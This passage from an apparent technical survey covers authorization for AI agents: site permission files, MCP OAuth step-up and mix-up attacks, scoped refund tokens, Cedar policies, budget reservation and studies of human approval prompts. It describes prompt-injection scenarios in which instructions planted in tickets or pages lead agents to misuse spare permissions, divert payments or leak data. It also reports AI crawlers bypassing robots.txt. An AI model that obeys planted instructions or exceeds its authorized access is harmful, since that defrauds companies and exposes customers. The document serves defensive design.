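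Action guidelines cover behaviour that isn't tied to a single button or form, such as impersonating an administrator or sending unsolicited messages. Each combines a keyword such as `MUST NOT` with a plain-language sentence. The file can also direct agents to an MCP server or another programming interface, which Marro and colleagues consider nearly always better than clicking through pages.

Software on the agent's side can enforce resource rules exactly. Marro and colleagues wrote a Python library that sits between the agent and its browser. When the model tries to submit a form, the library can check the rule and block the attempt before it reaches the page. Guidelines go into the model's prompt, where they may influence its behaviour but can't guarantee compliance. A hostile site can also plant instructions in them, so Marro and colleagues advise agent developers to treat the file as untrusted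 input.

The format deliberately leaves enforcement to each site. A site can count requests and cut off an agent that exceeds the limit, but it can't tell whether a person confirmed a submission, because the form looks the same either way. So the rule a company might care about most, human confirmation before a claim, depends entirely on the agent's operator.

Marro and colleagues expect the file to appeal to shops, booking services and document archives, which gain when an agent completes a task. Sites funded by advertising lose money when an agent visits instead of a person, and may prefer to charge for access or block it. A second program by the same group makes the file easier to write by crawling a site and turning instructions such as "don't let agents register an account" into rules for particular page elements.

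### The robots.txt precedent

Marro and colleagues model their file on `robots.txt`, a text file that websites have used since 1994 to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. Crawlers are programs that collect pages automatically, for example to build a search index. The IETF standard for `robots.txt`, *RFC 9309*, specifies rules that crawlers "are requested to honor" and states that these rules "are not a form of access authorization".

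Even so, the major search engines follow robots.txt. It is easy to publish and easy for software to read, and standard crawling libraries check it automatically. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) cites a study in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl also obeyed the files they encountered. Marro and colleagues expect the same pattern with agents, because once the popular browser-control libraries check `agent-permissions.json` by default, an operator would have to switch the check off deliberately, at some risk to its reputation.

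Other evidence points the opposite way. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tracked 130 self-declared bots for 40 days while varying the rules on their university's websites. Bots complied less often with stricter rules, and AI search crawlers rarely checked robots.txt. Some operators also disguise their crawlers. *terms.txt* (2026) reports Cloudflare's finding that Perplexity, an AI search company, used undeclared identities and changed networks to fetch pages from sites that had barred its crawler.

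Industry figures suggest compliance with `robots.txt` worsened during 2025. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that the share of AI bot requests that bypassed the file rose from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 to 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025. Digiday later reported TollBit figures that put the share at 30% by the last quarter of 2025. TollBit helps publishers charge AI companies for access, so it benefits when voluntary rules look weak.

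For `agent-permissions.json`, the most relevant cases are programs that fetch pages at a user's request. OpenAI states that `robots.txt` rules "may not apply" to its ChatGPT-User agent, because a person initiates each visit. Perplexity takes a similar view of its own user agent, while Anthropic says all three of its bots respect the file, as Search Engine Journal reported in August 2026. The same article cites TollBit data showing that ChatGPT-User reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had barred it by name. PPC Land (2026), also citing TollBit data, reports that about 15% of identified page-fetching agents broke such rules.

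The precedent is therefore strongest for search crawlers and weakest for agents acting on a user's behalf, the group Marro and colleagues want to reach. OpenAI reasons that rules for automatic crawling don't cover visits a person requested. That reasoning wouldn't apply to Marro and colleagues' file, which is written for exactly those visits, but an operator could still argue that its duty is to the user rather than the website.

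Site owners may not use the extra detail either. In the sample studied in *Web Crawler Restrictions*, 64.1% of `robots.txt` files contained only rules that applied to all crawlers, even though the format allows separate rules for each one.

### Whether agents.txt is enforceable

Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agent-First Web*, claim to have solved the enforcement problem. Their `agents.txt` file has a section for each type of visitor. In their example, a personal agent may read up to 100,000 tokens of content a day, a subscriber's agent has no limit, and a crawler gathering training data needs a licence. Bandara and colleagues write that the file "is not an honor system", because every request carries a header in which the agent states its purpose, and the server applies the rules for that purpose. If the header reads `Agent-Intent: training`, for example, the server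 applies the rules for training crawlers.

The agent fills in the header itself, so a company collecting training data could write `personal-use` and receive the terms meant for a personal agent. The example file's section barring malicious bots has the same weakness, because a malicious bot would not identify itself as one.

Bandara and colleagues propose that operators sign the header stating the agent's identity, much as mail servers sign email so that recipients can verify the sender's domain. A valid signature would show which company runs the agent but not what the company intends to do with the page. The server can enforce only what it can check itself. It can verify a subscriber's token and count requests, although an anonymous visitor can evade the count by changing networks.

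*AGENTS.TXT* (Cardillo, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, uses the same file name but makes a more modest claim. The file lists the services a site offers to agents, with the login method and request limit for each. Cardillo calls it "advisory to agents; it is not a trust boundary" and requires servers to enforce every limit independently. The quoted description applies equally to Bandara and colleagues' file.

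The two proposals also put their files at the same web address in incompatible formats. An earlier draft, *AGENTS.TXT* (Dutta, 2025), which has since expired, used a third format that required the file to begin with a hash (a short code computed from its contents). An agent that found the hash missing or wrong had to treat the whole site as closed. If a site published Cardillo's version at the location Dutta chose, an agent following this rule would stay out even though the site had allowed it in. The rule guards against damaged files, but only the agent applies it, so it can't stop agents that ignore the file.

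### Who writes the manifest, who checks it and what enforces it

| Format | Who writes it | Who can check it | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBound manifest | The server's developer, or the company with a generator | Anyone who can read the server's code | A container on the company's machine |
| `agent-permissions.json` | The website's owner | The site can count requests but can't see human confirmation | The agent's browser software, if its operator leaves the check on, and any blocking the site adds |
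| `agents.txt` (Bandara and colleagues) | The website's owner | The site can verify tokens and signatures but not intent | The site's server, partly on the agent's word |
| `agents.txt` (Cardillo) | The website's owner | The site, from the requests it receives | Separate controls on the site's server |

A company doesn't have to accept the developer's manifest for a tool server. AgentBox works without the developer's cooperation, so a security team can generate its own manifest from the code and compare the two. If the developer lists file access and the generator doesn't, the team can ask why. A team without the source code can start the server with tight limits, run the calls it needs and see which ones fail.

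*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches a manifest that names the tool server's version, lists each operation with its parameters, expires after a set time and carries the publisher's signature. The signature would let a company confirm that the manifest came from the publisher and covers the version it installed. The company would still have to check whether the permissions are justified, because a publisher can sign a manifest that requests too much. The sketch is illustrative, and nobody has validated it in production.

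This choice is easy for the payments server because the support company wrote it. The developer drafts the manifest, the security team compares it with a generated one, and AgentBox or a similar container enforces the result. But if an outside provider runs the email server on its own machines, the company can't put it in a container and has to trust the provider to follow its manifest. The company can still limit what it gives the provider, starting with the access token.

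## Requesting more access while the agent works

With step-up authorization, the support company can withhold refund access on the many tickets that need only a reply. When a tool server refuses a call, the agent's request for more access goes to the authorization server, which may ask a person, apply a company policy or do both. The company has to judge each request and make sure the extra access ends when the task does.

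MCP's authorization rules cover servers that clients reach over HTTP, and even there authorization is optional. A local server that communicates through standard input and output should take its credentials from environment variables, so the exchange below doesn't apply to it.

### From the first refusal to the first token

Suppose one MCP server at `https://tools.example/mcp` offers all four of the support company's tools, and the agent works on behalf of a support employee. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July 28 revision, sets out the exchange:

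1. The client calls the server without a token. The server answers with HTTP status 401 (unauthorized), the address of a metadata document and the scope the call needs, here `tickets:read`.
2. The client downloads the document, which lists the authorization servers that the MCP server accepts. If the 401 response gave no address, the client tries standard locations on the server's domain.
3. The client downloads the authorization server's own metadata, which gives its login and token addresses.
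4. The client identifies itself, for example with a web address that hosts a description of the client.
5. The client opens the authorization server's page in a browser. Its request names the scope, names the MCP server that will receive the token, and includes a hash of a secret the client has just generated. The employee signs in and approves.
6. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a one-time code. The client exchanges the code and its secret for an access token.
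7. The client repeats the original call with the token.

The secret in steps 5 and 6 is part of a technique called PKCE. A thief who intercepts the code can't exchange it without the secret. Naming the MCP server in the request ties the token to that server, which must reject tokens meant for other servers. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids the server from passing the client's token on to another service. The MCP server therefore uses its own key with the payment processor to pay a refund. That key may work for any amount, so a limit in the agent's token is enforced only if the MCP server checks it before paying.

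The agent now reads ticket 4512, in which a customer reports a broken lamp worth $80, and calls `issue_refund`. Its token lacks the scope, so the server refuses:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
  scope="refunds:create",
  resource_metadata="https://tools.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp",
  error_description="Refund permission required"
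```

The client adds `refunds:create` to the scopes it requested before, sends the employee through the approval page again and retries the call with the new token. The server should name every missing scope in one response, or the employee will have to approve them one at a time. After a few failed retries, the client should treat the refusal as permanent. An agent that works overnight and isn't acting for an employee authenticates as itself, and the authorization server decides whether to grant access from policy alone. Such a client may request the missing scopes or abandon the call.

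Some clients have handled this poorly. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), a user of the code editor Cursor reported in February that it offered no way to approve an extra scope during a session, so they had to log out completely and start again. Developers who expect this have good reason to request every scope at the first login, which defeats the purpose of step-up consent.

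### What the July 2026 checks prevent

The July revision made six changes to authorization, which Model Context Protocol groups together as "hardening".

| Change | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The client compares the issuer name (`iss`) in the authorization response with the one it expected | Stops the client from sending a code to an attacker's authorization server |
| The client keeps separate credentials for each authorization server and registers again if the MCP server moves to a new one | Stops credentials from one authorization server reaching another |
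| When it registers dynamically, the client states whether it is a web or a native application | Lets the authorization server apply the right checks, and stops it from rejecting a desktop program's local return address |
| The specification settles which standard address holds the authorization server's metadata | Stops clients and servers from looking in different places |
| The specification explains how to request refresh tokens, which a client can exchange for new access tokens | Lets a long task continue without another login |
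| The client keeps its earlier scopes when it steps up | Stops a new token from losing permissions that the task still needs |

The first change addresses mix-up attacks, which trick a client into attributing a response to the wrong authorization server. An ordinary web application deals with a few authorization servers that its developer chose, but an MCP host may deal with a dozen and discover new ones while it runs, as the security vendor Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* points out. The host therefore has more opportunities to make this mistake.

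Suppose the employee connects the agent to an outside parcel-tracking server whose authorization server belongs to an attacker. The client opens the attacker's login page, which redirects the browser to the support company's real authorization server. The employee sees a familiar page and approves. The real server returns a code, but the client treats it as coming from the attacker's server and sends it there with the PKCE secret. The attacker can then try to exchange both for a token to the company's tools. If the real server's response includes `iss`, the client detects that the issuer is the company's server instead of the attacker's and stops before sending the code.

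The comparison works only if the expected name is reliable. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) therefore requires the client to discard any metadata whose `issuer` differs from the name the client used to find it. Otherwise, the attacker could publish metadata under the company's name and pass the check.

A larger gap remains on the authorization server's side, because the July revision says servers *should* send `iss` but doesn't require it. If the response has no `iss` and the metadata doesn't advertise support for it, the client proceeds as before. In the parcel-tracking attack, the client would be reading the attacker's metadata, which would not advertise support. The company is protected only if its own authorization server sends `iss`, which a security team can test with a single login. A later revision of Model Context Protocol is expected to make the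 value mandatory.

Using separate credentials for each authorization server also protects clients if an MCP server is compromised. The MCP server's metadata can name a new authorization server at any time, so an attacker could name one they control. A client that registers again with the new server would give the attacker only a credential that works nowhere else, rather than exposing the credentials it already uses.

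The remaining changes mostly help non-malicious programs work together, but one of them, keeping earlier scopes, leaves the agent with a broader token than the next call requires.

### Writing a permission for one refund

The employee meant to allow an $80 refund on ticket 4512, but `refunds:create` allows any refund on any ticket. The company could define a scope called `refund-80-ticket-4512`, but it would need a new scope for every refund, and every program that handled one would have to parse the amount and ticket number from its name.

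Authorization details, which RFC 9396 defines, avoid this. The client sends them as a list of JSON objects in a parameter called `authorization_details`. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, give the example of transferring 45 euros to a particular merchant. The refund could look like this:

```json
[
  {
    "type": "https://support.example/types/refund",
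    "locations": ["https://tools.example/mcp"],
    "actions": ["create"],
    "identifier": "ticket-4512",
    "amount": { "currency": "USD", "value": "80.00" }
  }
]
```

`type` is the only field required in every object, and it determines which other fields may appear. The standard defines `locations`, `actions` and `identifier` for general use, while the support company added `amount` itself. The authorization server must reject an unknown type, an unknown field or a value that breaks the type's rules. A developer who misspells `amount` therefore gets an error instead of a refund permission with no limit.

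When one object lists several actions and several kinds of data in the reusable fields, it requests every combination of them. An agent that needs to read order histories and update addresses might list the actions `read` and `update` beside the data types `orders` and `addresses`. It would then also be able to update order histories. Putting each action and its data type in a separate object avoids this.

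Whoever defines a permission type decides what each of its fields means. For refunds, the company has to decide whether $80 is an exact amount or a maximum, and whether the agent may use the permission more than once. If the company forgets to address reuse, an agent with a one-hour token could refund the same lamp repeatedly. Lodderstedt and colleagues also warn that there is no standard method for comparing two permission objects. An authorization server needs specific code to recognise that permission to refund $100 covers a request for $80.

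The MCP specification doesn't list RFC 9396 among the standards its authorization is based on. A company that controls both its client and its servers can use the RFC's format today, but it can't assume that an off-the-shelf MCP client will use it.

### When the refusal contains the request

To send authorization details, a client has to know their format, which RFC 9396 leaves developers to find in documentation. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Remediation* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a way for software to find the format. The IETF's OAuth working group has adopted the proposal, and its first version as a group document is dated August 23, 2026.

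Under the draft, an authorization server publishes an address where clients can download a description of each type. The description can include explanatory text and examples, and it must include or link to a JSON Schema, which defines in machine-readable form the fields an object may have. The schema for the refund type could require an `amount` field containing a decimal number. A client could then check its request before sending it.

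The schema must require the `type` field to match the name the server lists for that type. Both of the draft's examples from the Norwegian health service break this rule, one because of a misspelling (`helseid_autorization`). A client that built its request from either schema would send a type name that doesn't match the listing. These are only illustrations, but they suggest that mistakes are easy to make in hand-written metadata.

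The draft's other mechanism makes such errors less likely, because the server that refuses a call also supplies the object to request. In the ticket 4512 example, the employee starts the task, and the agent calls `issue_refund` for $80 with a token that doesn't cover it. The server responds with status 401, the error code `insufficient_authorization` and a field called `authorization_remediation`, which encodes the refund object shown above. The server built that object from the failed call. The client copies it into a new request to the authorization server and receives a code once the employee approves. The client then exchanges the code for a token and repeats the call. The server checks the token and pays the refund.

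The draft's status code could confuse an MCP client. MCP uses 403 for a token with too few permissions and 401 for a missing or invalid one, so the client has to read the error code to know which problem it has. The draft also used 403 until an earlier revision changed it. Zehavi's slides for the IETF's Vienna meeting, *RAR Metadata & Error Remediation*, list an MCP enhancement proposal among the places where the design has drawn interest.

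To avoid unnecessary approvals, the server can add a short `authorization_reference`, usually a hash of the object. The client stores it with the resulting token. If a later refusal includes the same reference, the client can try that token first without interpreting the JSON. The server must leave the reference out when a token is good for only one use, as the refund token should be.

The draft recommends that the client try once with a stored token and once with a new one before giving up. If the new token brings the same refusal with the same reference, the client must stop. Without that rule, an agent could keep asking an employee to approve a call that will never succeed.

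### Servers that ask for too much

Both methods let the server that refused the call determine what the client requests next. An MCP client must treat the scopes in a refusal as authoritative for that operation. If the first refusal names no scopes, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. That list is meant to cover only basic functions, but a careless developer can put every scope in it.

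In Zehavi's draft, the client forwards an unsigned object that it may not understand. A compromised server could respond to an $80 call with a request for $800. The harness has the details of the call it just sent, so the company could program it to reject any returned object with a different amount or ticket number.

A token that a hostile server obtains this way should work only at that server, which limits what the attacker gains. This protection depends on the authorization server restricting the token to the recipient the client chose, which some authorization servers don't do, and on other servers rejecting tokens that weren't meant for them. If both fail, the hostile server can reuse the token elsewhere.

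I would expect more trouble from honest servers with broad scopes.

Tokens with spare permissions stay in the client, where an instruction planted in a ticket can get the agent to use them. The authorization server can limit the damage by refusing some requests. The support company could configure it never to issue this agent a refund permission above $100, regardless of what a tool server requests or who approves it.

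### Consent screens

For requests within that ceiling, the employee's approval may be the last check. Authorization details such as "refund $80 on ticket 4512" let the employee compare the request with the ticket, which they couldn't do if it said only "create refunds". If the client requests scopes and details together, the authorization server must show the employee the combined request.

But a permission for each refund also means a prompt for each refund, and more precise prompts help only if there are few enough for employees to read carefully. An employee who sees sixty a day will probably start approving them by habit, which is the fatigue that Wu and colleagues warn about.

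MCP's step-up also widens the token's scopes without checking again who is at the keyboard, according to WorkOS, an identity vendor. Anyone at an unlocked laptop could therefore approve the $80 refund. The company may accept that risk for $80, but perhaps not for a change to a customer's bank details. A separate standard, RFC 9470, lets a server require a recent or stronger login, but MCP doesn't include it.

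A confirmation box in the agent's own interface is even weaker evidence of approval, since the payment system can't verify that anybody clicked it. Kasselman and colleagues say an agent must not treat such a click as sufficient authorization. They want the harness to turn the click into an event at the authorization server, for example through CIBA, a protocol that can send an approval request to the employee's phone. But CIBA is designed for the client to start the process, and they concede it fits badly when the need for approval arises halfway through a task.

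Companies can also remove many of the screens. MCP has an optional extension for enterprise-managed authorization (Model Context Protocol lists the proposal as final). With it, administrators control which MCP servers the client may use, and employees no longer connect the client to each service by hand. Kasselman and colleagues describe a grant designed for this kind of setting. The employee signs in once with the company's identity provider. The client exchanges proof of that login for a signed statement addressed to another service's authorization server, then exchanges the statement for an access token.

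An administrator setting up one connection has more time to examine it than an employee facing a pop-up, but a mistake in the administrator's rule affects everyone it covers. Approving the company's tool server for all support staff still doesn't determine whether to pay out $80 on ticket 4512.

### How scopes accumulate

MCP servers may list only the scopes for the current call when they refuse it. If the client requested exactly those, its new token would lose the earlier ones, and the agent would need another approval to go back to a ticket it had already read. The July revision therefore tells clients to request the old and new scopes together. On ticket 4512, this has the following effect:

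| Step | Scope the step needs | Token after MCP step-up | Token limited to the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the ticket | `tickets:read` | `tickets:read` | Read ticket 4512 |
| Refund the lamp | `refunds:create` | `tickets:read`, `refunds:create` | Refund $80 on ticket 4512 |
| Email the customer | `email:send` | `tickets:read`, `refunds:create`, `email:send` | Email the address on ticket 4512 |

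The flow has no step for dropping scopes, so by the third step the agent can still issue refunds although it has finished with them. This becomes a bigger problem with ticket 4513. If the client keeps the same token, the agent already has permission to issue refunds and send email when it opens a stranger's message. An instruction hidden in that message to do either would not trigger a step-up, so no employee would see a request.

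Splitting the tools among three servers helps only partly. Each token would then work at only one server, so a thief who stole the email token couldn't issue refunds with it. But the agent would still hold all three tokens, so its effective permissions would be the same.

Short-lived tokens help if the client can't renew them unattended. But a refresh token lets it obtain new access tokens after the old ones expire, perhaps for weeks. Requesting a narrower access token doesn't solve this either. Lodderstedt and colleagues explain that the employee's original approval remains unchanged, so the client can use it later to request broader access again. The company has to withdraw that approval to end the client's authority.

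### Tokens for a single task

A safer arrangement keeps the broad token away from the agent. The company can run a small service, here called a broker, that uses OAuth token exchange to trade the broad token for narrower ones. When the agent starts ticket 4512, the broker obtains a token that can read only that ticket and expires after five minutes. When the refund is due, the broker obtains a second token for the $80 refund. The agent then starts ticket 4513 with no access left over from 4512.

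The broker has to work out the permission from facts the model can't alter, such as the price of the order and the existence of an approved return. If it simply exchanged tokens on the model's request, a planted instruction could lead the model to obtain a short-lived, narrowly worded token for the wrong refund. Each step also requires a call to the authorization server, so the agent stops working whenever that server does.

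Processing a refund may involve several internal programs, and an access token that passes through all of them can end up in a log or crash report. Someone who finds it there could start a new refund with a different amount. Kasselman and colleagues recommend another token exchange inside the tool server, which would replace the access token with a transaction token that carries the amount and a unique transaction number. The internal programs accept the transaction token for that transaction only, and an attacker can't change $80 to $800 or present it as an ordinary access token. The transaction token doesn't prevent an $80 refund that was wrong from the beginning.

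Narrow tokens don't replace the running total behind the daily limit either, since thirteen valid tokens for $80 would add up to $1,040.

### Whether agents need new standards

An OAuth token specifies what an agent may do, but the authorization server must identify the agent before issuing one. Companies already identify other software through workload identity, which gives a running program a short-lived cryptographic credential tied to its own identifier. The support agent's identifier might be `spiffe://support.example/agents/tickets`. Before issuing the credential, the company's system can check where the program is running and whether anyone has altered it. The agent then authenticates with the credential when it requests a token. Kasselman and colleagues prefer this to a fixed API key, which usually lasts for a long time and works for anyone who copies it.

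They argue that an agent is another workload and needs no identity system of its own. The draft combines existing standards and other drafts without defining a new protocol. Lombardo, one of the draft's co-authors, writes in *Assembly Required* that "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." He adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake already let workloads authenticate to their platforms without fixed API keys. Tabata (2026) makes a similar case about MCP in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, finding that none of the six July changes introduces a fundamentally new authorization concept.

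Even new proposals tend to reuse existing standards. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) addresses platforms that host many agents for each customer. The platform signs a statement identifying the agent, and the agent exchanges it for an access token following RFC 7523, an existing OAuth standard.

The opposing case is based on what individual tool calls require. In a draft, OpenID (2026) argues that MCP tools need more than OAuth: checking both the agent's and the user's identity on every call, determining which resources the call affects, and taking its parameters into account. A token that contains only a scope may meet none of these requirements when it arrives with a call to `issue_refund`. OpenID proposes translating each call into a query to a policy engine using the AuthZEN specification, which is also an existing standard, though not an OAuth one.

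People who work on OAuth haven't settled the question of tying authorized calls to particular tool arguments. The IETF's mailing-list archive (2026) shows 14 messages on the subject in the first three days of September, two of them from Zehavi.

Lombardo also acknowledges gaps, including mid-task approval and the use of transaction tokens across organisations. A newer draft, the OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge, addresses mid-task approval. The service the agent is calling issues a signed challenge, and the authorization server obtains approval and returns a token for that transaction alone. The signature would make the request harder to alter as it passes through the agent, a protection that Zehavi's unsigned object lacks.

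The assembly argument is convincing for identity and token delivery, but weaker for deciding what a token should contain. Kasselman and colleagues call the agent's assignment its "mission" and treat translating a mission into permissions as outside the scope of their draft. For the support agent, that means getting from "resolve ticket 4512" to "refund $80". Existing standards can carry that permission once somebody has worked it out.

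The last independent version of the draft by Kasselman and colleagues is dated July 6, 2026. The draft's record, last updated on September 9, lists `draft-ietf-wimse-aims` as its replacement. WIMSE is the IETF's working group on workload identity, and AIMS stands for Agent Identity Management System, the draft's name for the functions that manage an agent's identity and permissions. The group has adopted the text as a starting point and can still change it. The July version sought only "informational" status, so a supplier that promises to follow AIMS should specify which version it means and which of the underlying standards it has implemented.

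## Deciding each action: fixed rules, human approval or a predictive model

A token can permit one $80 refund, but a policy engine still has to decide whether to allow the call when the agent invokes `issue_refund`. The engine uses the principal (the support agent, acting for an employee), the action (`issue_refund`), the arguments (an order number and an amount) and the resource (the payments server). It may also need the current state, such as how much the agent has already refunded today and whether the order has an approved return. The call doesn't include this state, so the engine has to store it or look it up.

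### A refund rule in Cedar

Cedar is an open-source language for authorization rules. AWS uses it in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents, where a gateway sits between the agents and their tools. As AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains, the gateway intercepts each request and checks it against the rules before the tool receives it, which makes the gateway the enforcement point. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example rule for a refund tool. The support company could adapt it like this:

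```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Payments___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway identifier>"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "support-agent" &&
  context.input.amount_usd.greaterThan(decimal("0.0")) &&
  context.input.amount_usd.lessThanOrEqual(decimal("100.0"))
};
```

| Line | Meaning |
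|---|---|
| `permit(` | Allow a request that meets everything below. Cedar refuses any request that no `permit` rule matches, and a matching `forbid` rule overrides every `permit`. |
| `principal is ...` | The caller logged in through OAuth. |
| `action == ...` | The call is to `issue_refund` on the payments server. |
| `resource == ...` | The call came through this particular gateway. |
| `when {` | The conditions that follow must also hold. |
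| `hasTag`, `getTag` | The caller has a username, and it is `support-agent`. |
| `greaterThan` | The amount is positive. |
| `lessThanOrEqual` | The amount is at most $100. |

The last two conditions use Cedar's decimal functions because a refund can include cents. AWS's own example states a requirement of $500 or less but mistakenly tests for an amount below 500, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

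According to AWS, the only context a rule in AgentCore can use is `context.input`, which holds the arguments of the call. The rule can therefore cap a single refund but can't check the day's total or the record of approved returns. Similarly, a rule for `send_email` couldn't compare the address in the call with the one on the ticket. The company can fix this by redesigning `send_email` to take a ticket number and look up the address itself, so that the model never supplies an address.

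Some policy engines accept more inputs, including tool annotations from a trusted server. But even an engine that tracks how much the agent has spent each day can let it exceed the daily limit.

### Two refunds with $80 left

Suppose the engine reads the day's refund total from a database and refuses any refund that would take the total above $1,000. The total is $920 when two copies of the agent, working on different tickets, each request an $80 refund at the same moment. The engine reads $920 for one request and allows it because the new total would be exactly $1,000. Before the database records that refund, the engine reads $920 again for the other request and allows it too. The total reaches $1,080, although each check was correct for the total it used.

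Saha (2026), in *The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)*, an individual draft submitted to the IETF, proposes that the engine reserve the money when it makes the decision:

1. The enforcement point sends the engine a `decide` request for the $80 lamp refund.
2. The engine checks the remaining budget and reserves $80 in a single indivisible operation. It saves a record of the decision and then returns a permit.
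3. The enforcement point issues the refund.
4. The enforcement point reports whether the refund succeeded, failed, timed out or never started.

When the kettle request arrives, the engine finds $920 spent, $80 reserved and nothing left. The main part of its answer would be:

```json
{
  "verdict": "deny",
  "reason": "budget_exhausted",
  "budget": {
    "name": "refunds.daily",
    "dimension": "USD",
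    "limit": "1000.00",
    "remaining": "0.00",
    "window": "24h"
  }
}
```

The engine must check the budget and reserve the money in a single step, or the same race would occur inside the engine. If a company runs several copies of the engine, no two copies should be able to reserve the same money. A budget can also cover several tools, so that the agent can't exceed the limit by switching from `issue_refund` to a tool that issues store credit.

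An enforcement point that keeps requesting permits that reserve money, but never reports back, can use up the day's budget without paying anyone. Saha therefore recommends a deadline on each of these permits. If no report arrives by then, the engine logs the expiry and releases the reservation. But if the enforcement point pays for the lamp and crashes before reporting, the engine releases $80 that has already been spent, and the agent can overspend by that amount. The company would have to compare the engine's total with the payment processor's records to catch this.

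After such a crash, the enforcement point must not repeat the refund unless it can confirm that the payment never happened. Saha also recommends sending the processor an idempotency key derived from the permit, so that repeating the call doesn't pay the refund twice.

The draft is less clear on whether a refund may run without human approval. Its abstract rules out autonomous execution of any irreversible action. Saha advises against treating an action as reversible if undoing it depends on an outside party, and recovering a refund depends on the customer. However, the rule that sends irreversible actions to a person applies to the "auto" tier and doesn't mention "auto_capped", the tier for actions within a budget, where the refund tool would naturally belong. Under the abstract's stricter rule, an employee would have to approve every $40 refund.

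Speed shouldn't be an obstacle, since one decision and its report took about half a millisecond on a single machine in Saha's own implementation. The draft assumes that the enforcement point performs only the action it requested permission for, because the engine can't stop it from performing a different one.

### Harm within the rules

Reservations let the company enforce both of its spending limits. An attacker can still do damage without breaking them, as *NOMOS* (2026) illustrates. NOMOS turns written policies into fixed checks on tool calls. Its evaluation used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted instructions are meant to divert an agent from the user's task. On the banking tasks, attacks on an undefended agent succeeded 46.5% of the time with one model and 44.1% with another. With the checks in place, no attack that the benchmark counted got a harmful call through.

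However, the benchmark didn't count some actions that the rules allowed. Planted instructions still diverted payments to the account's existing payees. In one travel task, the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address named in the user's request, which the written policy didn't forbid.

The support agent has the same weaknesses. It could send a $90 goodwill payment that nobody decided to offer, or reply to the right address with the wrong customer's order history. The company can prevent some of these errors with more rules, such as requiring an approved return before any refund. For the rest, it can ask an employee, use a model to predict what the employee would decide, or generate a narrower policy for each task.

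### Asking a person

Employees know things that no rule contains, such as that a courier lost a vanload of parcels on Tuesday, but they may not think to use that knowledge when a permission prompt appears. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they don't approve everything by reflex.

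Anthropic obtained stronger evidence from a controlled test. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Most testers approved the command even early in a session, so fatigue explains only part of the problem.

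The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, and might have been more careful otherwise. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing approval prompts with its own classifier. Even so, a support employee would have to do several times better than these testers for approval to be a dependable safeguard.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and attributes 105 of them partly to problems with user review. In 80 cases, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases, the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do. For example, the command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains.

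Asking people to approve more actions can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred, and argues that routine requests use up the attention the reviewer needs for a dangerous one. One remedy is to let people decide common cases in advance.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of controlling an agent's actions, using 113 participants with no professional software background. All participants supervised the same simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Some approved each action separately, and some had a model review the actions. The others chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information,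 deleting something and reading private data.

The people who set rules blocked the least overreach, 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved each action and 14.5 points less than the predictive model. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they were still prompted for most decisions. In this group, 148 overreaching actions went ahead, and participants had approved 133 of them when prompted.

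The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but people weren't more careful with the remaining prompts. Eighteen prompts may be too few to cause the fatigue that Anthropic measured after fifty. The three set-ups also differed in several ways, so Yan can't attribute the result to any single feature. The support company should have its security team write the rules and use "never" wherever the answer is already known. For example, no employee should be asked to approve a refund for an order that doesn't exist.

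### What an approval prompt has to show

Some bad approvals happen because the approval prompt leaves out the relevant fact. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted instruction causes the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

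Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that violated the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
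| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, reorganised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of reorganising it is uncertain, because each prompt type had only 20 people. After adjustment, the estimated effect ranged from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they took twice as long as with the short description.

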